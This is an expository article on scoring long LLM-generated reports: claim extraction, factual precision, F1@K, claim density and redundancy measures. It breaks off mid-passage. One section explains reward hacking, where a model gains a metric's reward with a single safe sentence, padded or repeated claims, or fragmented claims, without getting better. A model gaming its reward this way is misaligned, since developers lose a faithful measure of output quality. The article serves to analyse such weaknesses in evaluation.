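# Atomic-claim density and redundancy metrics for long-form generated text

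## From factual precision to claim density

Claim density measures how much checkable information a text contains for its length. An evaluator splits the text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, which a reader can judge true or false in isolation. The evaluator discards claims the evidence does not support, repeats, and claims that do not help answer the prompt, then divides the number left by the length of the text. Redundancy metrics measure only the share of a text, or of its claims, that repeats content elsewhere in the same text. Researchers use both mostly on long texts that large language models (LLMs) write, such as research reports, literature surveys and biographies.

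Claim density grew out of work on factual precision, the share of extracted claims that the evidence supports. The unit of measurement for factual precision came from research on automatic summarization.

### Why a long report is hard to score

An evaluator can mark a short factual answer against a key, but a ten-page report has no key because two good reports on the same question may share few facts. A single sentence can also be partly true and partly false. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) broke down biographies written by ChatGPT and found an average of 4.4 separate facts per sentence. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some of the facts but not others.

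Many developers therefore ask another LLM to grade the whole report (LLM-as-a-judge). *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares such grades with expert judgments on texts averaging about 9,250 tokens (words or parts of words). Accuracy is mostly how often the judge ranked a pair of texts in the same order as the experts. It averaged 56.4% over 32 combinations of model and instructions, which included GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6 as judges, while guessing would give about 50%. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference answer to compare against, reached 67.4%.

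One of their cases shows how a grade can go wrong. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field in Gaussian, a chemistry program, for a catalyst whose molecular orientation is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long and mostly covered the program's field syntax and other general topics, with only a few sentences on orientation, the point of the question. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Chen and colleagues picked the case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common the failure is. Even with a better judge, an overall grade would still combine organisation, accuracy, coverage and style into one number, so a reader who sees a 9 cannot tell whether the report contains thirty facts or three hundred.

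Word count is easy to obtain, but it measures how much text there is to read rather than how much it claims. Length can also affect the grades LLM judges give. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that when five LLM judges compared answers with expanded versions of the same answers, three leaned towards the expanded versions, while Claude leaned slightly towards the originals. Those three also preferred a complete answer to a truncated one in 88 to 100% of cases, so they were not grading on length alone.

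Texts of similar length can also differ in how many claims they contain. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), four AI agents wrote memos from the same prompt, with a target of 900 to 1,200 words. Codex averaged 63.2 claims per memo, 31% more than DeepSeek's 48.4. These counts are per memo, not per word, so some of the gap may come from agents missing the target length.

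### Content units in summarization research

Summarization researchers ran into the same problem about twenty years earlier: people can choose different content from the same material and write equally good summaries. Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method in 2004, and *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) described it in full.

Several people each write a summary of the same source material. Annotators then look for information that recurs across the summaries and mark each piece as a *summary content unit*, which is at most a clause long. A unit's weight is the number of human summaries that contain it. In one example, six people summarized an industrial espionage case. All six mentioned that a manager named Lopez left General Motors for Volkswagen, so that unit has weight 6. Three dated the move to March 1993, so the date is a separate unit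 with weight 3.

To score a machine summary, the annotators add up the weights of its units and divide by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units. Suppose four human summaries yield two units of weight 4 and four units of weight 3. The highest possible total for a four-unit summary is 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. A machine summary with one unit of weight 4, two of weight 3, and one that no human included totals 10, so it scores 10/14, or 0.71.

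This score gives a perfect 4/4 to a summary consisting of a single weight-4 unit, a weakness that recurs in later metrics. Nenkova and colleagues describe the score as similar to precision and offer a second version, similar to recall, that replaces the size of the machine summary with the average number of units in the human summaries. If that average is six, the best possible total is 20, so the four-unit summary scores 0.5 and the one-unit summary 0.2. In a 2005 evaluation campaign, this second version separated the systems better and correlated more closely with human judgments of how well the summaries responded to the task.

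The method depends on several human-written summaries of every topic. Nobody has those for the open-ended prompts that people give to an LLM.

### FActScore and the equal weight of claims

Min and colleagues kept the small unit and dropped the human summaries. In place of a pyramid they used a knowledge source that readers trust, such as Wikipedia. Let $y$ be a model's response, $A_y$ the list of atomic claims in it, and $C$ the knowledge source. The score of the response is

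$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over all the prompts that it answers; refusals drop out of the average. The general procedure, splitting a text into claims and checking each against evidence, now goes by the name *decompose-then-verify*.

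The definition assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap, and that all claims are equally important. Under the last assumption, the claim that Mary I was queen of England counts as much in her biography as the claim that her reign began in July. This reverses the Pyramid method, in which weighting was central.

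Min and colleagues chose biographies because they fit the assumptions reasonably well. Human annotators removed irrelevant facts from biographies of 183 people and checked the rest against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, 71.5%.

The FActScore paper acknowledges that its metric measures precision but not recall, the share of the facts a good answer should contain that the response includes. It gives the example of a biography of Mary I that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. On 500 further biographies, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models of the time, both had a precision of around 40%, but Alpaca's biographies averaged 17.4 facts and Vicuna's 45.6. Their *detail level*, the number of supported claims in a response regardless of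 its length, therefore differed by a factor of about two and a half. Precision was also lower for facts later in a text, so cutting a biography short would tend to raise its score.

Min and colleagues recommend reporting the average number of facts and the abstention rate next to the score. According to the project documentation mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, the software by default lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten facts, so it penalizes neither an answer with eleven facts nor one with sixty.

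Measuring what precision leaves out requires a complete list of the relevant facts. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026), a single-author preprint, built such lists from Formula 1 timing data and asked models to explain strategy decisions such as pit stops. In the Portuguese part of the test, grok-4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, but covered only 46% of the relevant facts and came last on a score combining the two measures. Both margins were small, since gpt-5.5's precision was only 0.001 lower and five of the six models had combined scores between 0.61 and 0.65. The contrast with claude-sonnet-4-6 is clearer, since that model had a precision of 0.82 and covered 84% of the facts. In English, grok-4.3 had the best combined score of the six, so its short answers in Portuguese did not reflect a general tendency.

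### Crediting quantity with F1@K

For most prompts no complete list of relevant facts exists. Wei and colleagues offered a way around this in 2024, in the paper that presented SAFE, an evaluator that checks claims with Google Search. Their metric, F1@K, asks only whether a response contains *enough* supported claims, and an evaluator decides in advance how many are enough. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted it for an evaluator of their own. With $T$ extracted claims, of which the evidence supports $S$:

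$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

If $S$ is zero, so is the score. The last expression is the harmonic mean, which is close to the smaller of its two inputs when they are far apart. A response whose only claim is true has $P = 1$, but with $K = 60$ its recall is 0.017 and its F1@K is about 0.03. A response therefore can't score well with a single safe sentence, much as the target size prevented this in the recall-like Pyramid score.

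The score then depends on $K$, which Song and colleagues set, for each kind of task, to the median number of claims extracted from the responses of all the models under test. A response with exactly the median number of claims reaches full recall only if every claim has support. $K$ also depends on which models are compared, so adding several models that make many claims may raise it for all of them. Some tasks have a natural value for $K$. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) studies a setting in which the model receives a list of claims and has to include all of them, so $K$ is the length of the list. *Beyond Precision* (2026) returns to measuring recall against named facts. It extracts them from documents retrieved for the question, so the result depends on what the retrieval found.

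*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses F1@K to evaluate models trained for factual long-form writing, because a response must be both accurate and detailed to score high.

The formula has no term for length, so a response with 60 supported claims in 600 words scores the same as one with the same claims in 6,000 words. It also has no term for repetition or relevance, so a restated claim raises $S$ unless an earlier step removes it. Supported claims beyond $K$ add almost nothing to the score. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, has a similar ceiling in its Information Amount measure, which counts supported or intrinsically valid claims and adds one point for every 15, up to a maximum of 10 points at 136 claims. Below that ceiling, the easiest way to raise the score is to write a longer report.

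### Claim density

Claim density puts length in the denominator and is stricter about what belongs in the numerator. It is the number of unique, relevant, supported claims per unit of length, here 100 words:

$$\text{claim density} = 100 \times \frac{\text{unique, relevant, supported claims}}{\text{words}}$$

Computing it takes five operations. Take a 1,000-word report as an example.

1. Split the report into atomic claims. This yields 80.
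2. Check each claim against the evidence. The evidence supports 60.
3. Remove repeats. Of the 60, 12 restate another claim, which leaves 48.
4. Remove trivial claims, which are true of almost any subject of their kind (a footballer plays football), and filler claims, which have support but don't help to answer the prompt. Here 8 more claims are off topic, which leaves 40.
5. Divide by length. Forty claims in 1,000 words make 4 per 100 words.

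Factual precision uses only the first two operations, which gives 60/80 = 0.75. Skipping the third and fourth operations would have raised the density from 4 to 6 claims per 100 words.

The absolute figure means little without the rules used to split the text into claims. Min and colleagues' annotated biographies contain roughly one fact for every four words, compared with one claim for every 12.5 words in this example, so a finer splitter would produce a much higher count from the same page.

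The table compares the example with three invented variants, using $K = 60$ for F1@K.

| Report | Words | Extracted | Supported | Kept | Precision | F1@60 | Density per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 1,000 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 4.0 |
| Same claims, padded with empty prose | 2,000 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 2.0 |
| No errors, repeats or digressions | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
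| A short note | 100 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 4.0 |

Only density changes when the report is padded. Precision and F1@60 are the same for the 1,000-word and 2,000-word versions, although the longer one takes twice as long to read and adds no information.

The clean report in the third row has the same 40 useful claims as the example and none of its 20 unsupported ones, but F1@60 scores it lower because the example's repeats and digressions count towards the target of 60. With $K = 40$, the clean report scores 1.00 and the example stays at 0.86, so the order reverses.

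Density also fails to distinguish the first row from the third. An unsupported claim lowers density only through the words it adds, so a report in which a quarter of the claims lack support can tie with one in which every claim has support. A 1,000-word report can likewise tie with a 100-word note that has a tenth of the content. Anyone who reports density therefore also needs to report precision, which captures the difference in support, and the detail level, which captures the difference in the amount of content. Even together, the three metrics do not show whether the 40 claims are the ones the reader needed.

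Other papers use "claim density" for different quantities. *LLM×MapReduce-V2* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the number of unique claims divided by the number of claims extracted before deduplication. This ratio does not account for text length and is closer to an inverse measure of redundancy. By this definition, AutoSurvey, a system that writes literature surveys, had a density of 32% with an average of 423 unique claims per survey, while a plain LLM prompt had 75% with 79 unique claims. The study of investment memos uses "claim density" to mean claims per memo. OmniThink, a system for writing long articles, uses a related per-length measure called Knowledge Density.

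### From a score to a reward

All of these metrics began as ways to compare finished texts. Reinforcement learning instead uses a score to train the model. The model writes a response, a program assigns it a number called the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make responses with higher rewards more likely. This cycle repeats over many thousands of responses, and the reward is the only information the model receives about what its developers wanted.

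Imperfect scores can still show which model is more accurate if their errors affect every model in a similar way. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rescored biographies generated by ten models, using different LLMs from those in Min and colleagues' ChatGPT-based setup to split the text into claims and check them. GPT-4's score fell from 73.1 to 50.1 and the other nine scores also fell, but the ranking of the ten models stayed the same.

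Training removes this protection because it changes the texts being measured. It makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those that score well because of a mistake in the metric. A flaw that affects one response in a thousand hardly changes the average in an evaluation. But if that response earns a high reward, training makes similar ones more common, until the flaw may account for most of the score. This is called *reward hacking*, where the reward rises in a way its designers did not want and the output does not improve. It can happen without any intent on the model's part.

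A model can game each metric in a different way. If the reward is precision, it can write one safe sentence. If the reward is F1@K, it can write $K$ easy, well-documented claims at any length and repeat some of them if nothing removes the repeats. Claim density penalizes padding and, if the third operation works, repetition. It still rewards very short texts and claim fragmentation, which means splitting one piece of information into several smaller claims to raise the count without adding content.

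## Splitting a report into claims and checking them

In most systems, an LLM both splits the report into claims and checks them. Changing the LLM's instructions can change the number of claims, even when the report stays the same.

### How extraction works

Models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text, so evaluators extract claims from a small part of it at a time. FActScore goes sentence by sentence, while *DEER* shows the model the whole report but asks for the claims in only 20 sentences per request.

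The model then lists the claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) describes FActScore's prompt as a one-line request for independent facts, along with eight example sentences and the claims in each. Seven of the examples never change, and a search program picks the eighth for its similarity to the sentence being split.

A claim extracted from a sentence often no longer identifies its subject. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein that mentions special relativity and then the Nobel Prize. The second half is extracted as "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is, so a repair program puts the name back.

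Conditions and comparisons are harder to restore than names. A report on a blood-pressure drug might say "It worked better in older patients." To check that sentence in isolation, a reader needs to know which drug, at what dose, and whether "better" means better than in younger patients or better than another drug. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) uses one step to resolve references such as pronouns and another to rewrite claims that still lack a comparison or a condition. Two doctors reviewed 469 of the resulting claims and judged 96.4% faithful to the source and 96.0% complete. A similar review of 410 claims in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found only one factual error, but 13 claims (3.2%) that readers couldn't interpret without the surrounding text.

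*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) presents Claimify, a claim extractor that identifies sentences with several plausible readings when the context does not show which is right. The paper also tests whether the context missing from a claim would change its verdict, which separates harmless omissions from serious ones.

The last step drops text that evidence could not confirm or refute, such as advice or expressions of taste. The prompt in *TriQua* (2026) limits extraction to sentences, or parts of sentences, that an outside fact-checker could in principle judge true or false.

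### One sentence, five claims or fifteen

Careful extractors can still disagree about where one claim ends and the next begins. Wanner and colleagues examined a 31-word sentence by GPT-4 that gave the date and place of Alfred Hitchcock's death and praised the films he left behind. One of the methods they tested extracted five claims from it, while the researchers extracted fifteen by hand. The table shows both lists, slightly shortened.

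| Five claims | The same content as fifteen claims |
|---|---|
| He died on April 29, 1980 | He died; it was in April; it was on the 29th; it was in 1980 |
| He died in Bel-Air, California | He died in Bel-Air; Bel-Air is in California |
| He left a rich legacy | He left a legacy; the legacy is rich |
| The legacy includes suspenseful and thrilling films | It contains films; they are suspenseful; they are thrilling |
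| The films captivate and inspire audiences and filmmakers | They captivate audiences; they captivate filmmakers; they inspire audiences; they inspire filmmakers |

Both lists cover the whole sentence and add nothing to it. If the evidence supports the whole sentence, precision is 1.0 with either list, but density is 16 claims per 100 words with the five-claim list and 48 with the fifteen-claim list. If the sentence had the wrong year, precision would fall to 0.80 with five claims and to 0.93 with fifteen.

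Claims can also overlap, so that one mistake counts several times. FActScore's method split a sentence about the mathematician John Nash into nine claims, several of which repeat an earlier claim and add a detail. Three of the nine state that he earned his degrees from the Carnegie Institute of Technology, so if the sentence had named the wrong institution, a third of the claims would have failed.

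### How far the extraction method moves the score

To measure the effect, Wanner and colleagues applied each extraction method to the same 6,000 biographies and computed FActScore. They also checked whether each claim followed from the sentence it came from. The biographies came from Min and colleagues' study, in which 12 language models each wrote biographies of 500 people.

| Extraction method | Claims per biography | FActScore | Claims that the source sentence supports |
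|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, a claim-checking dataset | 20.2 | 33.0% | 98.1% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 33.8% | 93.9% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 97.2% |
| FActScore's examples with another instruction | 32.9 | 34.9% | 97.2% |
| PredPatt, a grammar-based program | 33.2 | 24.1% | 86.0% |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% | 96.0% |

The score for the same texts ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, depending on the method used to split them into claims. PredPatt, which splits sentences by their grammar before an LLM rewrites the pieces as full sentences, gave the lowest score. It turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil". PredPatt also changed the ranking of the models. GPT-4's biographies scored highest under every other method but came third under PredPatt, behind those of ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B.

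Without PredPatt, the scores lie within 2.3 points of each other, but the number of claims still varies by a factor of more than two. The WiCE prompt and the researchers' own prompt gave the same score, 33.0%, from 20.2 and 43.5 claims respectively. A finer split can leave factual precision almost unchanged because it adds supported and unsupported claims in similar proportions, but it raises claim density because the number of claims grows while the number of words stays the same.

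The examples in the prompt affected the number of claims more than the instruction did. Two prompts with different instructions but the same examples produced almost the same number. The count rose to 43.5 when Wanner and colleagues used examples they had split by hand as finely as they could. They followed the philosopher Bertrand Russell's definition of an atomic fact, which is that a thing has a property or that things are related to each other.

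They recommend discarding claims that the source sentence does not support, so that claims the extractor made up don't count against the text. To compare extractors, they use DecompScore, the average number of supported claims per text. It favours finer splits, which help an evaluator locate an error. But an extractor could also raise its DecompScore by paraphrasing the same claim repeatedly, as Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics*.

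### Measuring the quality of a split

Huang proposes three measures that together detect missing content, invented content and repeats. They rely on a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges entailment, the relation in which one statement, if true, makes another true. Let $c$ be the original text and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ the claims that the extractor produced:

$$\text{completeness} = P(a_1, \dots, a_n \text{ together support } c)$$

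$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[c \text{ entails } a_i]$$

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_{C} P(C)\,\log P(C)$$

Completeness is the NLI model's estimate of the probability that the claims, merged into one text, support the original. Correctness is the share of claims that follow from the original. For semantic entropy, the program puts two claims into the same cluster $C$ if either entails the other, and $P(C)$ is the share of claims in that cluster. With natural logarithms, four claims in separate clusters have an entropy of 1.39. If two are paraphrases of each other, the entropy falls to 1.04, and if all four are, it falls to zero.

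An extractor that returned the original text unsplit would do well on completeness and correctness but have zero entropy. A list of unrelated claims would have high entropy but fail the other two tests. High scores on all three therefore rule out several kinds of bad split. They don't determine how fine a split should be, because the entropy of $n$ claims with no overlap is $\log n$, which keeps rising with $n$, from 1.61 for five claims to 2.71 for fifteen.

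The measures also depend on the NLI model. Huang trained one on claims that the model Qwen3-32B had extracted from Wikipedia summaries. It classified 99.1% of the test pairs correctly, but those pairs came from the same synthetic process as the training data. On MultiNLI, a general entailment test, its accuracy was 72%, compared with 94% for an existing model, so it may be less reliable on texts unlike Wikipedia summaries.

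Tran and colleagues add checks for more specific faults, and a program that repairs some of them. One check is the entity preservation rate. If $E(S)$ is the set of names, dates, numbers and amounts in the sentence $S$, and $E(c_i)$ the set in claim $c_i$, then

$$\text{EPR} = \frac{|E(S) \cap \bigcup_i E(c_i)|}{|E(S)|}$$

The program requires a value of 1 by default, because losing a single name or date can reverse a verdict. But the formula pools all the claims, so the Einstein sentence scores 1 even when one of its claims has only "he" in place of a name. Catching the pronoun requires a separate check. A condition such as "in older patients" contains no name or number, so an extractor could drop it without lowering the score.

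Another check analyses the grammar of each claim and flags any that contain more than one proposition, such as two joined clauses that each have a subject. The program then splits the claim between the propositions. In the tests, this repair reduced the share of compound claims by 47 to 100% relative to the unrepaired lists. An LLM that repairs its own list can create new compound claims while fixing old ones, so the pipeline allows only one LLM repair per sentence. The check doesn't split joined nouns such as "Paris and Berlin", so it would keep "audiences and filmmakers" together in the Hitchcock example, where Wanner and colleagues separated them.

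Tran and colleagues also changed the method for comparing an extractor's claims with a reference list. Earlier evaluations counted shared words, which penalises an extractor for writing "X is big" where the reference has "X is large". Their Semantic-F1 converts each claim into a vector that represents its meaning, finds the most similar claim in the other list, and averages these similarities in both directions. Its scores are 15 to 32 points higher than those of the word-based measure. Several extracted claims can match the same reference claim, so an extractor that turns two reference claims into five isn't penalised for the extra three. This is reasonable for judging coverage, but an evaluator can't use Semantic-F1 to decide whether two or five is the right count.

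### Which claims to check

FActScore and SAFE check every claim they extract. This works better for biographies, where most sentences state facts, than for answers that mix facts with advice and opinion. Song and colleagues designed VeriScore for mixed texts, so it extracts only verifiable claims. According to the definition reproduced in *VeriFastScore* (2025), each of these claims describes a single event or state with all the modifiers it needs, such as time and place. Those modifiers are often in a neighbouring sentence, so an extractor that follows this definition also needs the surrounding text.

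*Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains that VeriScore sends each claim to a search engine as a query and has a model judge the claim against the results. Across eight kinds of long-form task, human evaluators found the claims VeriScore extracted more sensible than those from competing methods.

The restriction changes what density measures. A text that gives good advice may have a low density under VeriScore even without padding, because advice contains few verifiable claims. The restriction also doesn't determine how finely to split a text into claims. An evaluator who treated the praise of Hitchcock's films as opinion would keep two claims from the list of five and six from the list of fifteen.

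### Checking support in research reports

An evaluator can check a claim in a research report against the page it cites or against anything on the web. The results can differ, as two cases in *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) show. One report cited a UK government page for the claim that the competition regulator closed its investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the page gives the date as 3 November. Another correctly put the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion but cited a page that, according to the Wayback Machine web archive, had never existed. Both claims fail a check against the cited pages, but the second would pass a check against the web. Between 10 and 20% of the claims in the study could not pass a check against their citations.

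The verification prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) asks for verdicts on both the citation and the fact. The citation verdict may use only the source that the report cited, while the fact verdict may use all the evidence supplied. Extra sources can therefore show that a claim is true, but they can't change the verdict on its citation.

Many sentences in a report have no citation of their own. *DEER* sorts a report's claims into six types and checks three of those types.

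| Type of claim | Does the program check it? |
|---|---|
| Carries its own citation | Yes, against the cited page |
| Relies on a citation earlier in the same section | Yes, against that citation |
| Relies on a citation in a previous section | Yes, against that citation |
| Repeats the report's own content, as in a summary | No |
| States general knowledge or the author's own results | No |
| Needs a source, but the report gives none | No |

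Suppose one sentence cites a source for the efficiency of a solar cell, and the next attributes the gain to the cell's layered structure without a citation. A model identifies the earlier sentence as the one that the second depends on, and the program checks the second sentence against the earlier citation. If $C(s_i)$ is the set of citations in sentence $s_i$, and $R(s_i)$ the set of earlier sentences it depends on, the program uses

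$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k)$$

In a test on 131 such claims, this method recovered on average 74% of the right citations, and 71% of the citations it returned were right. Collecting every citation within a 15-sentence window recovered 93%, but only 56% of those were right. The test covered only claims whose type the model had identified correctly, so the figures for a whole report may be lower.

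A claim is supported if the cited document clearly and directly contains its core facts, such as its figures and causal links. For example, a source that reports an efficiency of 46.2% supports the claim that efficiency is above 45%. *DEER* then computes claim factuality (the share of checkable claims that are supported) and evidence coverage (the share of all claims that are checkable). If a report makes 100 claims, of which 70 are checkable and 56 are supported, its factuality is 0.80 and its coverage is 0.70. Deleting the citations from the 14 checkable but unsupported claims would raise factuality to 1.00 and lower coverage to 0.56, provided no earlier citation covered them. Those claims would still be just as doubtful, so readers need both scores.

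Human checks of the system were small. To test extraction, people listed 728 claims in two reports, an average of 7.2 per paragraph. GPT-5-mini, working on 20 sentences at a time, listed 5.2 per paragraph, and an LLM judge found that its list covered 91% of the human claims. GPT-5 listed more claims, 6.0 per paragraph, but covered slightly fewer of the human ones, 89%.

Two people judged whether 100 claims were supported. They labelled 82 as supported and only 5 as unsupported, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with 94% of these 87 labels. The inexpensive configuration that the developers selected had an accuracy of 77.0% on the original claims. With so few unsupported claims, most of its errors must have been rejections of claims that the human judges accepted, which lower a claim count. The developers also built a test with falsified versions of supported claims, made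 by negating the meaning or altering numbers. The program's accuracy on this test was 88.5%, so it does catch many false claims.

Checking 1,000 claims this way costs about $0.95. Checking them by hand is far slower. The pilot study for *DeepFact* (2026) found that one report can contain hundreds of verifiable statements, and that a single difficult claim can take hours to check because the evidence is scattered across technical sources.

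### Content that does not split well

An argument loses its structure when an extractor turns it into a list. A writer who states "If the bank raises interest rates, unemployment will rise" isn't claiming that the bank will raise rates or that unemployment will rise, so an evaluator who checks those two pieces separately is checking claims the writer never made. *TRUST Agents* (2026) keeps the pieces together with a logical formula that records whether they are alternatives, conditions or parts that must all hold. If the model can't produce a valid split, the system treats the whole statement as one claim. A count of claims doesn't include the formula, so a report that connects ten facts into a sound argument scores no better than one that lists the same ten facts.

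The extractor also has to keep comparisons whole, because "Drug A works better than drug B" does not follow from "drug A works" and "drug B works". The evidence has to be comparable too. Two pages may give different success rates for the same drug because their trials used different doses or patients, and the prompt in *CompareDR* includes a warning that different operating conditions are not a contradiction.

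Hedged judgements can change meaning during extraction. The prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) prohibits hedges in claims, so "the treatment may reduce mortality" could become "the treatment reduces mortality". A source with weak evidence would not support the stronger claim, and the report's correct, cautious statement would be counted as unsupported. Keeping the hedge can make the claim too easy to support, since very weak evidence is enough for "may". In the medical reviews that Jung and colleagues use as their reference, the certainty of a finding is part of the conclusion, so removing hedges loses content.

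A figure in a table means little without its row and column headings. A table with ten countries and five indicators contains 50 figures and very few words. An extractor that turned each cell into a claim would report a very high density, while one that read only sentences would find no claims. Tables are also awkward as evidence. *CompareDR* does not allow formulas or tables from PDFs to establish exact arithmetic on their own if they are marked as unverified.

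The conclusions readers most want from a research report often draw on several sources and may not appear on any single page. A checker that looks for the whole claim in one document will reject such a conclusion even if the documents together justify it. *CompareDR* lets a checker combine evidence but not supply missing premises. The evaluator usually has to reconstruct the reasoning as well. According to *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), current research agents do not record which passages led to which claim or how they weighed conflicting evidence.

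Experts find these judgments difficult too. Jung and colleagues report that when two experts compared claims from AI-written medical conclusions with systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, they chose the same label for only 69.1% of the claims. The best LLM judge agreed with the experts 69.5% of the time on average, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

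## Detecting repetition

The third operation in computing claim density removes repeats. In the earlier example, 12 of the 60 supported claims restated another claim, so the redundancy is 12/60, or 0.20. A program can look for repeats in the wording, in pairs of paragraphs, or in the extracted claims, and these approaches can give very different results for the same text.

### Repeated wording

The cheapest measures take the raw text as input and need no language model. An *n-gram* is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and the share of repeated n-grams is

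$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

A text that never uses the same run of $n$ words twice scores 0. A seven-word sentence contains four runs of four words. If the sentence appears twice, the two copies contain eight runs but only four different ones, so rep-4 is 0.5.

Rep-n can miss a paraphrase. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu et al., 2025) includes two paragraphs about teamwork in its instructions to a judge model. One opens with "Teamwork is essential for achieving organizational goals" and the other with "Achieving organizational goals greatly depends on teamwork". The second sentence adds nothing to the first, but they share no four-word sequence, so rep-4 is 0. Rep-2 is 0.17, because two of the twelve word pairs are repeats. Lowering $n$ catches a little more of the paraphrase, but it also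 counts pairs such as "of the", which recur in any text.

The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, or 1 minus rep-1. A lower ratio indicates more redundancy. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) applies it to financial analysts' reports, after reducing words to their root forms and excluding function words such as "the". It found no significant change in the ratio for reports that analysts developed with generative AI. The ratio is a rough guide, since a report about one company has to keep using the company's name, and any text reuses more of its vocabulary as it gets longer.

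Compression measures repetition without a fixed $n$. A program such as gzip replaces a string that has occurred before with a short pointer to the earlier occurrence. The *compression ratio* is the compressed size divided by the original size, so a lower ratio means a more repetitive text. Ordinary prose also compresses, because common words and phrases recur, so a ratio is informative only alongside the ratio of a comparable text. Gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 words, so it misses a passage that recurs after a longer gap. Other compressors, such as LZMA, can search much further back.

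Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, compared compression with a token-by-token account of where a text came from. They studied 2.51 billion tokens of output from a program that used Llama-3.3 70B to extract information such as diagnoses, medications, summaries, and questions with answers from 167,034 patient case reports. They classified each token by the field where the program stored it, and for generated text also checked whether the identical string had occurred before.

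| Origin of the tokens | Share of the output |
|---|---|
| Patients' case reports, first occurrence | 4.2% |
| Generated text, first occurrence | 6.7% |
| Further copies of the case reports | 67.5% |
| Generated text that had occurred before | 11.9% |
| Identifiers, labels and similar data | 9.7% |

Only the first two rows, 10.9% of the total, are unique content. The next two, 79.4%, are redundant. Most of the redundancy came from the storage format. The program attached source text to the items it extracted, so a patient's case report appeared an average of 42.8 times in that patient's records. The figure for generated free text alone is better evidence of how the model writes. In that text, 64% of tokens belonged to strings the model had already produced, but many of these strings were short entries in a fixed format, which are more likely to be identical than paragraphs in a report.

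Compression gave similar results without using these categories. Gzip reduced the whole output to 5.9% of its original size and the unique part to 22.5%. LZMA reduced them to 3.1% and 14.7%. Across four compressors, the ratio of compressed to original size was 2.7 to 4.7 times as high for the unique part as for the whole output.

The two methods gave different results for the patient summaries. The model wrote one summary per patient, with no copied source text and almost no identical strings, so by origin the summaries were entirely unique. They still compressed by 81%, because clinical summaries have similar phrasing and structure even when they describe different patients. A low compression ratio can therefore indicate a uniform style rather than repeated information.

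Neither method detects paraphrases well. Lazem and Teahan checked 76,400 generated strings for near-duplicates using MinHash, which estimates how much two texts overlap in their short sequences of words or characters. Counting strings with more than 85% overlap as duplicates lowered the unique share only from 57.8% to 56.3%. They concluded that the repetition was mostly verbatim rather than paraphrased, but the test shows only that few strings differed by just a word or two. A real paraphrase has far less than 85% overlap, so the test would have counted it as unique. A compressor also detects little of the repetition in the two teamwork sentences, because the only long string it can replace is "achieving organizational goals".

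### Pairs of paragraphs

Fan and colleagues built DeepResearch-ReportEval to score research reports on quality, redundancy and factuality. They had seen research systems rely on a few sources and repeat the same material in several sections with slightly different phrasing. In their experience, a judge model that reads the whole report at once often misses this repetition, so they designed a separate procedure to measure redundancy.

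The procedure divides the report into paragraphs and gives the judge two at a time. The judge scores each pair from 0 to 4, where 4 means almost no repetition, 3 means one or two minor repeats, and 0 means nearly everything is the same. Its instructions are to count repeated viewpoints, examples and data even when the wording differs. In the accompanying worked examples, two paragraphs about teamwork get a 1, and an exact copy gets a 0.

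A report with $k$ paragraphs has $n = k(k-1)/2$ pairs, and its score is the average over all of them:

$$\text{Score}_R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Score}_R(\text{pair}_i)$$

The average hides isolated repeats. A report with 20 paragraphs has 190 pairs. Suppose one paragraph is an exact copy of another and all the other pairs score 4. The report's score is then (189 × 4 + 0)/190 = 3.98, only 0.02 below the maximum. More extensive copying doesn't lower the score by much either, as these invented reports show:

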